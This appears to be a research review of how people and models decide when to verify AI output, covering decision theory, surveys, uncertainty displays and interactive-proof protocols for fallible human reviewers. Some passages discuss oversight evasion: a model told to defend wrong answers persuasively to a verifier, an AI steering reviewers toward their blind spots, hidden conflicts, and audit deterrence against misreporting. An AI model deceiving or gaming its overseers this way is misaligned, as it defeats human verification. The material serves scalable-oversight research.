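Checks so far have had a fixed quality, but in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) the worker chooses how much effort to put into checking, with diminishing returns. The worker can also do the task by hand, and redoes it by hand after catching an AI error. The best policy is always to do everything by hand, delegate everything and check it, or delegate everything without checking. Mixing these is never better, because the worker's payoff is a straight line in the share of tasks delegated. If delegating is worth slightly more than working by hand, the worker does best to delegate every task.

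Small differences between workers can therefore produce very different behaviour. A worker who becomes slightly better at spotting AI errors may switch from doing everything by hand to delegating everything, while still missing many errors. The switch benefits the worker but may hurt the employer. A more accurate AI can have the same effect on workers who are poor at checking. These effects occur even though no one in the model is biased, and Huang and colleagues find that overestimating the AI's accuracy makes the problem worse.

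### Many answers and little time

The cost of a check is mostly the time it takes, and the value of that time depends on what else needs checking. Kuhle models this for research papers. Readers ignore, verify or trust each paper according to the author's reputation, which serves as p, and the thresholds have the same form as in the running example. But readers have a fixed total amount of attention, so the cost of a check settles at the level where the demand for checking matches the attention available. As AI makes papers quicker to write, readers have more papers to check with the same attention, and this cost rises.

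The same arithmetic applies to someone reading AI answers. Suppose the answers are spread evenly over p and the user has just enough time to check those between 0.30 and 0.925. If twice as many answers arrive, the user can check only half that range, and the best half is from 0.55 to 0.8625. With ten times as many, the best range is from 0.75 to 0.8125. As the number of answers keeps growing, the number of checks stays the same but the share of answers checked falls towards zero, and the user accepts almost all answers above 0.8 and rejects almost all the rest without checking. We should therefore expect a sensible user who gets more AI output but no more time to check a smaller share of it. Kuhle shows that the trend reverses if AI reduces the attention needed for a check proportionally faster than it reduces the effort of writing.

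A quick first look can help to decide where the few careful checks should go. Kiyani and colleagues prove that if the quick score is calibrated, some best policy has the same two-threshold form as the ideal user's. The proof compares three losses at each score and picks the smallest. In the running example, the average loss relative to knowing every answer's status for free is

E[min{0.3, 4(1 − p), p}],

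where the terms are the losses from checking, accepting and rejecting. A calibrated score can still leave this loss high, as with the badge that always reads "75%". The score also needs what Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness, meaning values near 0 or 1, which let the user skip the careful check.

You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, asks how much a quick look can achieve at best. A reader looks briefly at K items and then verifies at most B of them. Only a fraction r of the items are informative, meaning that verifying them would reduce the reader's uncertainty about the question at hand. The quick look gives each item a noisy score. Its quality, J, is the mutual information between the score and whether the item is informative, measured in bits. If verifying one informative item yields I bits, You proves that the total gain is at most

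I · B · (r + 0.59 √(JK/B)).

The bracket is an upper limit on the hit rate, the share of verified items that are informative. Without screening, it equals r. Multiplying out gives the scaling law, which has one term proportional to B and another that grows with √(JKB).

Suppose a reader has 100 items, 5% of which are informative, and has time to verify ten. Picking ten at random yields 0.5 informative items on average. A very weak screen of 0.001 bits can raise that average to at most 1.09. Screening 400 items instead of 100 doubles the screen's contribution and raises the maximum to 1.68. Verifying 20 of the original 100 would instead raise it to 1.83. In theory, then, screening four times as many items is nearly as good as doubling the time for careful checks.

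This is only an upper limit. Ranking items by score and verifying the top B achieves the same square-root growth in You's proof, but the proof assumes a weak screen and lets B grow in proportion to K. When a reader has time to verify only a fixed number of items as the pile grows, the benefit of skimming more depends on how far the best scores stand out from the rest. If the scores follow a normal distribution, You's approximation puts the screen's contribution in this example at about 0.14 informative items for a pile of 100 and 0.19 for a pile of 400, so quadrupling the skimming adds very little. Skimming more helps much more when the scores have a heavy tail, with a few items far above the others. As a practical test, You suggests that if doubling the pile does not noticeably improve the best few candidates, there is little point in doubling it again.

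The law measures information, not payoff. A perfect check resolves the most uncertainty when p is 0.5, but in the running example it is worth the most at p = 0.8, where accepting and rejecting both earn zero on average. Before subtracting the effort it takes, a check there is worth 0.8, against 0.55 for a more uncertain answer with p = 0.55. A user with time for only a few checks should therefore use them on answers near the point where accepting and rejecting are equally good. *NOVA* (2026), which studies scientific discovery through AI, also cautions that, without a model of how an item's rank relates to its chance of being valid, there is no general formula for dividing effort between generating candidates and verifying them.

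### What people say about checking

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about their everyday use of ChatGPT. The survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and used mostly open questions. Of those who used such systems, 38% said they always checked the output, 51% said they checked it selectively and 11% said they never did.

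The selective checkers gave reasons that fit the decision model quite well. A quarter of participants said that whether they checked depended on the consequences of an error. They checked material for university essays or work, but not simple facts or matters of no personal importance. One respondent said they were more likely to check when a wrong answer would have a larger impact, when they were less able to judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when the answer seemed illogical. In the running example, these correspond to a higher loss from errors, a less informative private signal and a lower p.

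Others relied on intuition and checked when an answer felt strange. This takes almost no time, but it misses errors that sound plausible. Only 3% explained why they did not check, and some of them clearly assumed the answers were accurate. One person had thought ChatGPT was reputable, and another trusted that the information came from valid Google sources. Better information about error rates might lead these people to check, but a faster way to check probably would not.

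The figure of 38% who "always" verify is probably an overestimate. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and noticed that some participants who claimed to verify everything also accepted summaries uncritically. They cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked. In a more recent survey, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of respondents said high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. Their average answers about the time checking takes and whether they knew how to do it were near the middle of the scale.

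### Three ways of showing uncertainty

If users check answers they doubt, showing them where the AI is uncertain should direct their checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 US residents, 48 in each of four groups. Most had a degree, all had passed a screen for prior experience with language models, and none worked in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with a prepared AI response. Four of the responses were right and four were wrong. Participants could open the links in a response or search the web before answering.

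One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a single bar for the whole output, based on the model's own estimate. For the relation display, the researchers split the response into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, and drew these as a diagram with an uncertainty figure on each part. The token display shaded individual words in red according to how improbable the model had found them when generating the text. In the results below, an asterisk marks a significant difference from the group that saw no uncertainty:

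| | None shown | Whole output | Relations | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a link | 55.7% | no significant fall | 31.8%* | no significant fall |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | no significant fall | 24.7%* | no significant fall |
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |

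None of the displays increased checking or accuracy. The relation display reduced checking substantially, and the token display made people agree with the AI more often. Confidence in the AI's answers was about the same in every group. The paper's text and table give somewhat different figures for link clicks, so I trust the direction of the effect on clicks more than its size.

People who saw the relation display checked less, but they may have been selective rather than careless. They searched the web for 34% of the wrong responses and only 16% of the right ones, while the group without uncertainty information showed no significant difference between the two. Both groups were about equally accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants used the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. If so, it saved them some effort, though they did not finish any faster. Relying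 on the diagram is risky because it came from the same model as the answer, and the researchers deliberately left its uncertainty figures overconfident, as such figures usually are.

Checking also didn't help much. One participant who reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident got half the questions right, the same score as accepting every response. A layperson's web search on a hard medical question may well miss half of all errors, and the checking range for such a check is narrow. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of granularity, because the three displays also differed in how they looked and in how the researchers computed the uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, since each level of detail needs its own method.

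### When language models check a partner

Measuring how far people depart from the best checking policy is hard when nobody knows their costs. Chu and Huang (2026) avoid this problem in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* by stating the costs in the task. Their October 2026 benchmark tests language models, not people. Each of its 324 scenarios has three consecutive decisions and describes an unreliable partner, the available actions and all the relevant probabilities and fees, so the researchers can compute the best action exactly.

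In 74 of the scenarios, the model can begin by paying to test either of two sources of work, one of which may later be replaced. Testing was the best first move in 42 of these scenarios and not worth the fee in the other 32. Seven models got 28.2% of first-stage decisions wrong, compared with 10.1% and 4.2% at the two later stages. Most of the first-stage errors were needless tests, which the models bought 108 times; they skipped a worthwhile test only 21 times. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 had no expected benefit even before the fee, because no result could have improved the later decisions.

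GPT-5.6 Sol made no first-stage errors in these scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 cases where it should have skipped it. Claude Haiku 4.5 bought 21 needless tests and skipped eight that it should have bought.

The errors often had small consequences. In one scenario, a test with a fee of 0.30 reduced later expected losses by only 0.046. Six of the seven models bought it, which raised the expected total from 10.009 to 10.262, or about 2.5%. Over the whole benchmark, the average decision fell short of the best available action by between 0.2% and 8% of the gap between the best and worst actions, depending on the model.

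When Chu and Huang supplied the exact probabilities in 24 other scenarios, Haiku corrected six errors but made five new ones, so knowing the probabilities was not enough to fix the problem. Nor was being willing to check. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Sonnet always bought a worthwhile audit but never chose the division of work that would have revealed the same kind of information along the way.

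These models mostly checked too much, whereas the usual worry about people is that they check too little. A likely reason is that the fee for checking is only a number in the model's prompt, while a person has to spend time. Anyone who uses a language model to stand in for a person should therefore be careful about assuming that people check as often as the model does.

### Poor judgement or a sensible response to cost?

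There is good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier work in which users relied on an AI less when verifying its recommendation took less mental effort than solving the task. The reasons people gave Ryser and colleagues also suggest that they roughly weigh the stakes against the effort. Undetected errors do not show that anyone chose badly, because even the ideal user accepts the answers that are 95% likely to be right without checking them, and about one in twenty of those is wrong.

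Other behaviour is harder to defend. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some checked a chatbot's claims by asking the same chatbot. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot that had a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong. Warmth doesn't make an answer slower to check or more likely to be right, so the time it takes to check cannot explain this.

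A more general test is what people do when they don't check. The effort of checking can explain why someone skips the check, but not why they then accept the answer instead of rejecting it. In the running example, a user for whom checking takes too much effort should reject any answer with p below 80%. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could withhold an answer when they were unsure, and many did so when working alone. Once they could consult an AI, they almost stopped withholding answers, even when they were paid for accuracy. Some may have believed that the AI was nearly always right, but then their mistake was in their beliefs about p, which the effort of checking doesn't explain.

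Each reading is probably right for some people and some tasks, but a checking rate alone cannot show which one applies. A researcher would also need to know how accurate the answers were, how accurate users believed they were, how long a check took and how many errors checking caught. Few studies measure all of these. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether people judging AI outputs spend the right amount of time on each one. According to the agenda, the best policy is to decide quickly on both very easy and very hard cases.

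A decision not to check can be sensible for the user but bad for someone else. Suppose an employee loses 1 when a wrong answer gets through, while the employer loses 4. If a perfect check costs 0.3, the employee does best to skip it whenever an answer is more than 70% likely to be right, but the employer would want checks up to 92.5%. For an answer that is 80% likely to be right, the employer earns nothing on average if the employee accepts it unchecked and 0.5 if the employee checks it, even after bearing the full cost of the check. Training the employee to estimate that likelihood more accurately would not help, because the employee's estimate is already correct. The employer could make checking quicker, since the employee would check this answer if doing so cost less than 0.2, or make errors matter more to the employee. Huang and colleagues also consider paying for verification directly.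 In their model, this leads more workers to check what they delegate, but the employer must be able to observe whether they checked.

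## Verification protocols for people who make mistakes

So far this report has treated a check as a single step that finds an error with some known probability. This works for a fact the user can look up, but less well for a fifty-step derivation or the timetable of a large conference, which the user could not have produced and may not have time to check in full. The user can still ask about parts of such an output. Since the 1980s computer scientists have studied how much a weak checker can establish in this way, and recent work extends their theory to checkers who sometimes make mistakes.

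### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof is an exchange between a powerful but untrusted prover and a verifier with far less computing power. The prover makes a claim, and the verifier asks questions, usually chosen partly at random, before accepting or rejecting it. A proof system is sound if the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. It is complete if the verifier usually accepts a true claim from an honest prover.

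Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a matrix product. An AI system multiplies two large tables of numbers, A and B, and claims that the result is C. The user can check this with a test by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, which takes much less work than redoing the multiplication. The user picks a random column t of zeros and ones, multiplies B by t and then A by the result, and compares this with C times t. The two always match if C is right, and they differ for at least half of the possible columns if C is wrong anywhere. A wrong product therefore passes five tests with a probability of at most 1/32.

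Classical theory assumes the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every test correctly, so extra tests make the verdict safer and their only downside is the time they take. For a person, each extra test is also another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If someone makes a mistake on one test in ten, and every mistake shows up as a mismatch, they would accept a correct product only 12% of the time after 20 tests.

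### A review with a limited number of rounds

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, an AI system claims that its conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement: each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and no two overlapping sessions may share a speaker or a room. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15, the schedule fails the requirement that those two sessions not overlap, however well the AI argues for it.

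Three numbers describe a round:

- The false-pass bound q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly executed check. If there are J requirements and at least one is violated, a random draw finds a violation with probability at least 1/J, so q = 1 − 1/J.
- The execution reliability c is the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly. (Earlier sections used c for the cost of a check.)
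- The response reliability a is the lowest probability that an honest AI answers the question adequately.

A false claim fails a round if the person executes the check correctly and the check exposes the flaw. This happens with probability at least c(1 − q), so a false claim passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

Kuhle's detection rate η, from the previous section, corresponds to c(1 − q). Separating the two factors is useful because a better-designed check lowers q, while a clearer display or a more careful reviewer raises c.

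The organiser keeps a running evidence value that starts at 1. Each passed check divides it by q̄, and a failed check sets it to zero and ends the review with a rejection. The organiser accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim. To allow for fatigue, the organiser also limits the number of rounds and rejects the claim if the value has not reached 1/δ by the last one. Clarifying questions use up rounds without adding evidence.

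With δ = 5%, the value has to reach 20. The table assumes that q = 0.5, as in the matrix test, and that the AI answers adequately 98% of the time.

| | c = 0.9 | c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a false claim passes one check, at most | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Evidence value after five passes | 19.9 | 30.4 |
| Passes needed | 6 | 5 |
| Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Chance of accepting a true claim, at least | 47% | 86% |

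The more reliable reviewer needs only one fewer check but has a much stronger guarantee of accepting true claims. Human error does little harm to soundness here, because one more check makes up for it. It harms completeness much more, and adding checks makes that worse.

Suppose the reviewer also wants to accept at least 80% of true claims. With c = 0.99, a review of five, six or seven checks meets both targets. With c = 0.9, no length meets both, because soundness requires at least six checks and completeness allows only one. Zhang and colleagues call the set of lengths that meet both targets the effective region. If this region is empty, the bounds cannot guarantee that the review will meet both targets, though it still might.

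### Why the guarantees hold

Take a false claim whose evidence value is currently M. The next check passes with probability at most q̄, which raises the value to M/q̄. Otherwise the value falls to zero. The expected value after the check is therefore at most

q̄ × (M/q̄) + 0 = M.

A supermartingale is a quantity that is never expected to rise, given everything that has happened so far. Ville's inequality says that if a supermartingale starts at 1 and is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For example, a gambler who starts with £1, cannot go into debt and plays a game that is fair or unfavourable has at most a 5% chance of ever holding £20, since a higher chance would push their average holding above £1.

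The argument still holds if the AI adapts its answers based on earlier questions, because it does not require the rounds to be independent. It also holds no matter when the review stops, provided the reviewer accepts only at the threshold. However, it requires q and c to be valid in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

For a true claim, the reviewer is certain to accept if every answer is adequate and every check is executed correctly until the value reaches the threshold. If that takes K rounds, the probability of acceptance is at least

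(a₁c₁)(a₂c₂) … (a_K c_K).

The soundness guarantee assumes the worst case for false claims, that a botched check always passes them, while the completeness guarantee assumes that a botched check always fails true ones. In practice, some botched checks will probably pass and others fail. If half of the less reliable reviewer's botched checks pass regardless of the truth, a true claim gets through six rounds about 65% of the time instead of 47%.

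To act on the protocol's verdict, a user also needs some idea of how often the AI is right, because an evidence value of 20 does not mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true. Suppose only one in ten of the claims that reach the less reliable reviewer is true. The guarantees then allow as few as 65% of the accepted claims to be true, which is below the minimum of 80% that the ideal user in the running example needs to accept an answer without a further check.

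### Long lists and single flaws

Six checks are enough when each has an even chance of exposing a false claim. The odds are rarely that good for a schedule. With 20 requirements and one conflict, a random draw misses the conflict 95% of the time. At c = 0.9 this gives q̄ = 0.955, and the organiser needs 66 passes to reach the threshold. Even if the AI always answers adequately, the guaranteed chance of accepting a conflict-free schedule is then about 0.1%. To raise it to 90%, the organiser could get no more than about one check in 560 wrong.

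In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the protocol needs 332 passes to check a schedule with 100 requirements. If the organiser has time for only 20 passes, the protocol rejects every schedule, good or bad.

An organiser would prefer to follow up suspicious entries. Zhang and colleagues allow this as long as each round uses a random draw with a probability fixed in advance. Only the random draws then count towards the guarantee. With 20 requirements and a random draw in half of the rounds on average, the number of passes needed doubles to 132. The follow-up questions may well find more conflicts in practice, but nobody can prove how many they would find if the AI is trying to hide them.

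The organiser would do better to check every requirement on a list this short. Someone with c = 0.99 who checks each requirement once accepts a flawed schedule with probability at most 1%, and a sound one with probability at least 82% if the AI's answers are adequate. With random sampling, the same person needs 60 checks, and the bounds weaken to 5% and 55%. Sampling makes sense when the list is too long to check in full and a false claim would have to break many of its requirements.

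*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies computations that consult a human expert many times. It calls a computation robust if changing a small fraction ε of the expert's answers never changes the conclusion. A verifier can confirm the conclusion of a robust computation by spot-checking a number of answers roughly proportional to 1/ε. The paper cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol works for every computation, because the result of a non-robust computation may depend on every answer being correct, and the verifier then has to check them all.

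In Chen and colleagues' model, the human expert's answers define what is correct, and the verifier is an algorithm that makes no mistakes. They argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make errors, and a conclusion that a few errors could overturn means little. That is reasonable for a judgement about overall quality, but one double-booked speaker is still a conflict in a schedule, and one bad clause can ruin a contract. Random spot checks are weakest for claims that something contains no errors at all.

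### Several small checks or one large one

Whether to split a review into parts depends on how reliably a person can do each part. Zhang and colleagues model execution reliability as

c = f(e, ξ) · exp(−ℓ / r(ξ)),

where e is the effort spent on the check, ξ is the reviewer's expertise, and ℓ is the cognitive load, meaning how much the reviewer must read and keep in mind. Both f and r increase with expertise, and f also increases with effort. Fatigue enters through the limit on rounds, and in one example c also falls by 0.001 with each round.

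Splitting a fixed amount of effort over more checks leaves less for each one and gives a true claim more chances to be wrongly rejected. But each check also has a lower load, and the soundness bounds of successive checks multiply. A single exact check has no other bound to multiply with, so if the person gets it wrong 6% of the time, its false-acceptance bound is 6%, even though the method is perfect.

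The worked comparison uses 20 × 20 matrices, with targets of 5% for accepting a false claim and 10% for rejecting a true one. Both reviews get 120 units of effort. Multiplying the matrices directly has a load of 0.20, which gives c = 0.938. Five Freivalds tests have loads between 0.010 and 0.014.

| | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
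| One direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five small tests | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues point out that the result depends heavily on the assumed loads. If the direct multiplication had a load of 0.10, it would meet both targets and beat the small tests on completeness. The comparison also avoids the main disadvantage of splitting, which is that each test gets less effort. Their formula caps f at 0.995, and both reviews reach this cap, so dividing the effort by five does not lower f. With half the total effort, the formula reduces the small tests' guarantee for true claims to 81%, below the target, but leaves the single check's guarantee unchanged.

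An AI-written summary is usually called faithful only if the source supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people who give one verdict on a whole summary apply this rule. They had five language models score each sentence in four collections of summaries, then compared the human verdicts with both the lowest and the average sentence score. The average matched the human verdicts better for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two. Depending on the collection, between 2% and 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful contained a sentence that all five models rejected. An annotator re-examined 78 of these sentences and found 61 unsupported.

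People who give one overall verdict therefore seem to accept some summaries that are only mostly right. This is a different problem from high load in the formula, because the reviewer may read everything and still answer the wrong question. A list of small yes-or-no checks prevents that.

Small checks also make reviewers more consistent. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had three annotators rate long summaries for faithfulness. Their scores had an average standard deviation of 14.0 points out of 100 when they rated whole summaries, and 7.8 when they judged one clause at a time. Some of that difference comes from averaging many small judgements, and reviewers who agree can still be wrong. Krishna and colleagues also found that judging a random half of the clauses gave a similar ranking of the summaries to judging all of them, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A random half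 is therefore enough to estimate what share of a summary is supported, but it can't establish that a summary has no errors, because it will miss a single false clause half of the time.

### Spot checks as a deterrent

A spot check can also work without catching most false claims, by making them unprofitable. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) studies a Trader and a Risk Manager, both played by the language model GPT-4.1. The Trader proposes a trade and attaches up to four checkable claims, such as that the risk is within the limit. The Risk Manager audits each proposal with a fixed probability, checking a budget of B randomly chosen claims.

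If the Trader gains V from getting a bad trade approved and loses L when caught, and honest and misleading reports take equal effort, misreporting does not pay when

d(V + L) ≥ V,

where d is the probability of detection. With V = 1 and L = 2, d must be at least one third.

When 30% of proposals were audited, 0.6% of the approved trades broke the rules if the Risk Manager checked one claim per audit, and 1.0% did if it checked all four. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the threat of a single random check deters false claims throughout the report, but their own condition for deterrence suggests otherwise. Auditing 30% of proposals can detect at most 30% of false reports, which is below the required third. If a report contains one false claim, one-claim audits catch it at most 7.5% of the time, and L would have to be more than 12 times V to deter it. In the main experiment, bad approvals also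 stayed below 1% with no audits at all, so the most likely explanation is that the model rarely tried to cheat.

The one-claim audits may also have been unable to find what the full audits found. None of the one-claim audits failed, whereas 26% of the full audits did. Checking one of four claims at random should catch at least a quarter of the reports that a full audit would catch, or about 6% of all audited reports.

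Deterrence works only if the prover responds to penalties, and a determined liar would pass the same one-claim audit at least 92.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' soundness guarantee holds for any prover but needs many more checks. Bańka and Chudziak also assume that audits are perfect and leave noisy ones to future work. If a person with c = 0.9 carried out the audits, the detection probability would fall from 7.5% to 6.75%.

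### Simulations with language models as verifiers

Zhang and colleagues' experiments involve no people. They draw on a procedure from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), in which one language model, the prover, defends an answer with three to five checkable sub-claims and a second, the verifier, accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest one. An answer counts as accepted unchanged if the verifier accepts and the prover has never changed its answer. The experiments test whether such answers are right more often than the rest.

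The researchers used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They also used 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is harder and covers more fields.

| Test: prover and verifier | Right, if accepted unchanged | Right, if not | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA: Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 15% | 67% |
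| GPQA: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 4% | 54% |
| GPQA: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 | 57% |
| HLE: Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 22% | 32% | 25% |
| HLE: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 31% | 37% | 73% |

In the first row, the verdict is almost as informative as the two badges in the running example. The ideal user would accept the first group of answers and check the second. On HLE, the same two models produced a verdict that was useless or slightly misleading, and the ideal user would reject both groups. Even with the stronger pair, accepted answers were right only 59% of the time, so the user would still need to check them. A user who had seen only the GPQA results would trust the verdict on HLE far too much.

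The exact figures also seem to depend on the set-up. For Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA, Sedoc and colleagues' headline result is 84.2% accuracy on the 77% of questions accepted unchanged, while the table shows 93.5% on 55% of questions.

Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each GPQA question. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these defences, and 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. This is reassuring, but the tests cover only two kinds of deception, and soundness has to hold against every kind. None of these rates estimates q, c or δ, because the verifier model follows no prescribed checks and has no evidence threshold.

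### Who supplies the numbers

The theorems take q, a and c as given. For a schedule or a matrix product, q follows from the structure of the task, and this is the most convincing part of the framework. The values of a and c have to come from evidence about the AI and the reviewer. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people can perform these checks reliably, and that the values in their examples are illustrative.

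Measuring c takes more than giving people some checks and counting mistakes, because the bound has to hold after every possible exchange, including one in which the AI gives accurate answers but lays them out so that they are easy to misread. An average success rate is weak evidence about such cases, and it also hides differences between people. If half of the reviewers have c = 0.99 and half have c = 0.81, the average is 0.9, but the guarantee for the second half is worse than the one in the table.

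The available figures are only loosely comparable. *Quantifying the Validity of Routine Neonatal Healthcare Data*, a study of newborn records in Ghana, cites a 15% error rate for checking data by eye, a task close to the conference organiser's. At that rate (c = 0.85), the matrix-style review still needs six passes, but its guarantee for true claims falls from 47% to 33%. In the Ghana study, two people checked the data separately and compared results. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), three people evaluated the work of AI coding systems. Measured against the group's eventual consensus, one evaluator was wrong on 23.77% of judgements about one system, while majority votes were wrong on about 5%.

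Adding reviewers helps most when their mistakes are independent. If two people each independently miss 15% of errors, both would miss only 2.25% of them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors, which a second reviewer with the same bias would repeat.

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes a different assumption, that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but runs into the same difficulty. The fraction depends on which questions one counts. People might be wrong on very few of the questions they normally meet, but a trained AI could steer the exchange towards those few. A commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. The reply suggested giving some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, or raising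 ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lowering it a little. The second method would give a workable value for ε, but no evidence that people's error rate is below it.

People also make mistakes in choosing what to check. In a consultancy, one expert argues for an answer and a judge questions them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies, most often because they failed to extract the key evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), 52% of the judges' mistakes in consultancies involved not getting key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Drawing questions at random from a list protects against this because the AI has no influence over what the organiser asks, but any gaps in the list weaken the protection.

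Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment that would fill some of these gaps. Participants would have the same total time to review the same claims in one pass, in small checks with fixed evidence, or in small checks with evidence on request. Recording each check would show whether a wrong verdict came from a poor question, an inadequate answer or a mistake in carrying out the check.

### Claims that do not decompose

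The closest existing test with people is an older one, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), by William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought. It used claims about film reviews. An expert read a review, made a claim that was clearly true or clearly false, and built a small tree of sub-claims and quotations to support it. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The claim counted as true only if every step passed, the same weakest-link rule as in the schedule review.

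The 49 trees covered 24 true claims and 25 false ones, with about four steps each in the deeper version. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the best settings for combining judgements, the stepwise method accepted one of the 25 false claims and ten of the 24 true ones. The less reliable reviewer in the earlier table similarly accepts few false claims but rejects about half of the true ones. If every step of a true claim was equally likely to pass, each passed about 81% of the time.

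However, the experimenters chose those settings after seeing the data, and the results were fragile. Different judges' estimates for the same step varied widely. Under another plausible rule, which required the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates to exceed 50%, the method accepted nine of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones. Trees with sub-claims did not clearly outperform simpler trees that went straight from quotations to the claim.

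The causes of the errors matter more here than the rates. In eight of the nine falsely accepted trees, judges didn't notice that key evidence was missing. For example, one claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the details that showed this were too scattered across the review for a short quotation to convey. A judge could read that step carefully and still accept it. In the protocol's terms, c might be high while q was close to 1.

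Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer may convey that a film is good through two paragraphs of description without saying so directly. Ought expected larger trees to help, and they might, but the experiment did not test this. Ought's staff also chose claims that suited small trees, so results would probably be worse for less convenient claims.

The organiser of a schedule can list requirements in advance so that every conflict violates at least one of them. Nobody can write such a list for the claim that a review is favourable, or that a research programme is promising. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this point about AI safety research. Such research might require judging how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming, and experts may disagree about that however finely they divide the task. Dividing it still helps if people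 judge the parts better than the whole. But without a known chance that a false conclusion fails one of the parts, passing them all adds nothing to the evidence value, and the reviewer has only opinions about the parts, with no guarantee about the conclusion.

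## Scoring an AI by what a bounded user does with its report

When nobody can check an AI's conclusion step by step, an evaluator can still observe how well people do by relying on it. A user acts on the AI's report, and once the truth is known, the user's payoff becomes the AI's score. An AI can often raise this score by misstating a probability if the user is noisy, but never if the user is ideal.

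### Why payoffs are proper scores

Suppose the AI reports a probability r that its answer is right, and the user takes the best action a*(r) for someone who believes r. The AI's score is then

S(r, θ) = u(a*(r), θ).

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, prove that this score is proper in every decision problem. If the AI's own estimate is p, its expected score from reporting r is

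E_p[u(a*(r), θ)] ≤ max over a of E_p[u(a, θ)] = E_p[u(a*(p), θ)].

The inequality holds because a*(r) is only one of the available actions. The equality holds because a*(p) is by definition the best action for someone who believes p. The right-hand side is the AI's score for reporting p, so no other report can score higher.

Hu and Wu (2024) prove the converse in one line in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. For any proper score S, there is a decision problem in which the action is to name a probability r and the payoff is S(r, θ). Because S is proper, a user who believes p does best by naming p, so the best-response payoff is S(p, θ). Every proper score therefore measures how well an ideal user does in some decision problem. Chen and Waggoner say their half of the equivalence is neither surprising nor difficult and may be older than their paper. Hu and Wu credit the equivalence to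 Frongillo and Kash.

In the running example without checking, an AI that is 90% sure has an expected score of 0.5 whether it reports 0.81, 0.9 or 0.99, because all three are above the user's acceptance threshold of 0.8. The score is therefore proper but not strictly proper. Exaggerating never raises the AI's expected score, and lowers it only if the report crosses the threshold as a result.

A graph makes the result easier to see. Each action's expected payoff is a straight line in p, and the ideal user's expected payoff, G(p), is the highest of these lines at each p. The highest of several straight lines is always a convex curve, one that never bends downwards. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, show that the same argument covers truthful auctions as well as scores. The AI's report selects a tangent to the curve:

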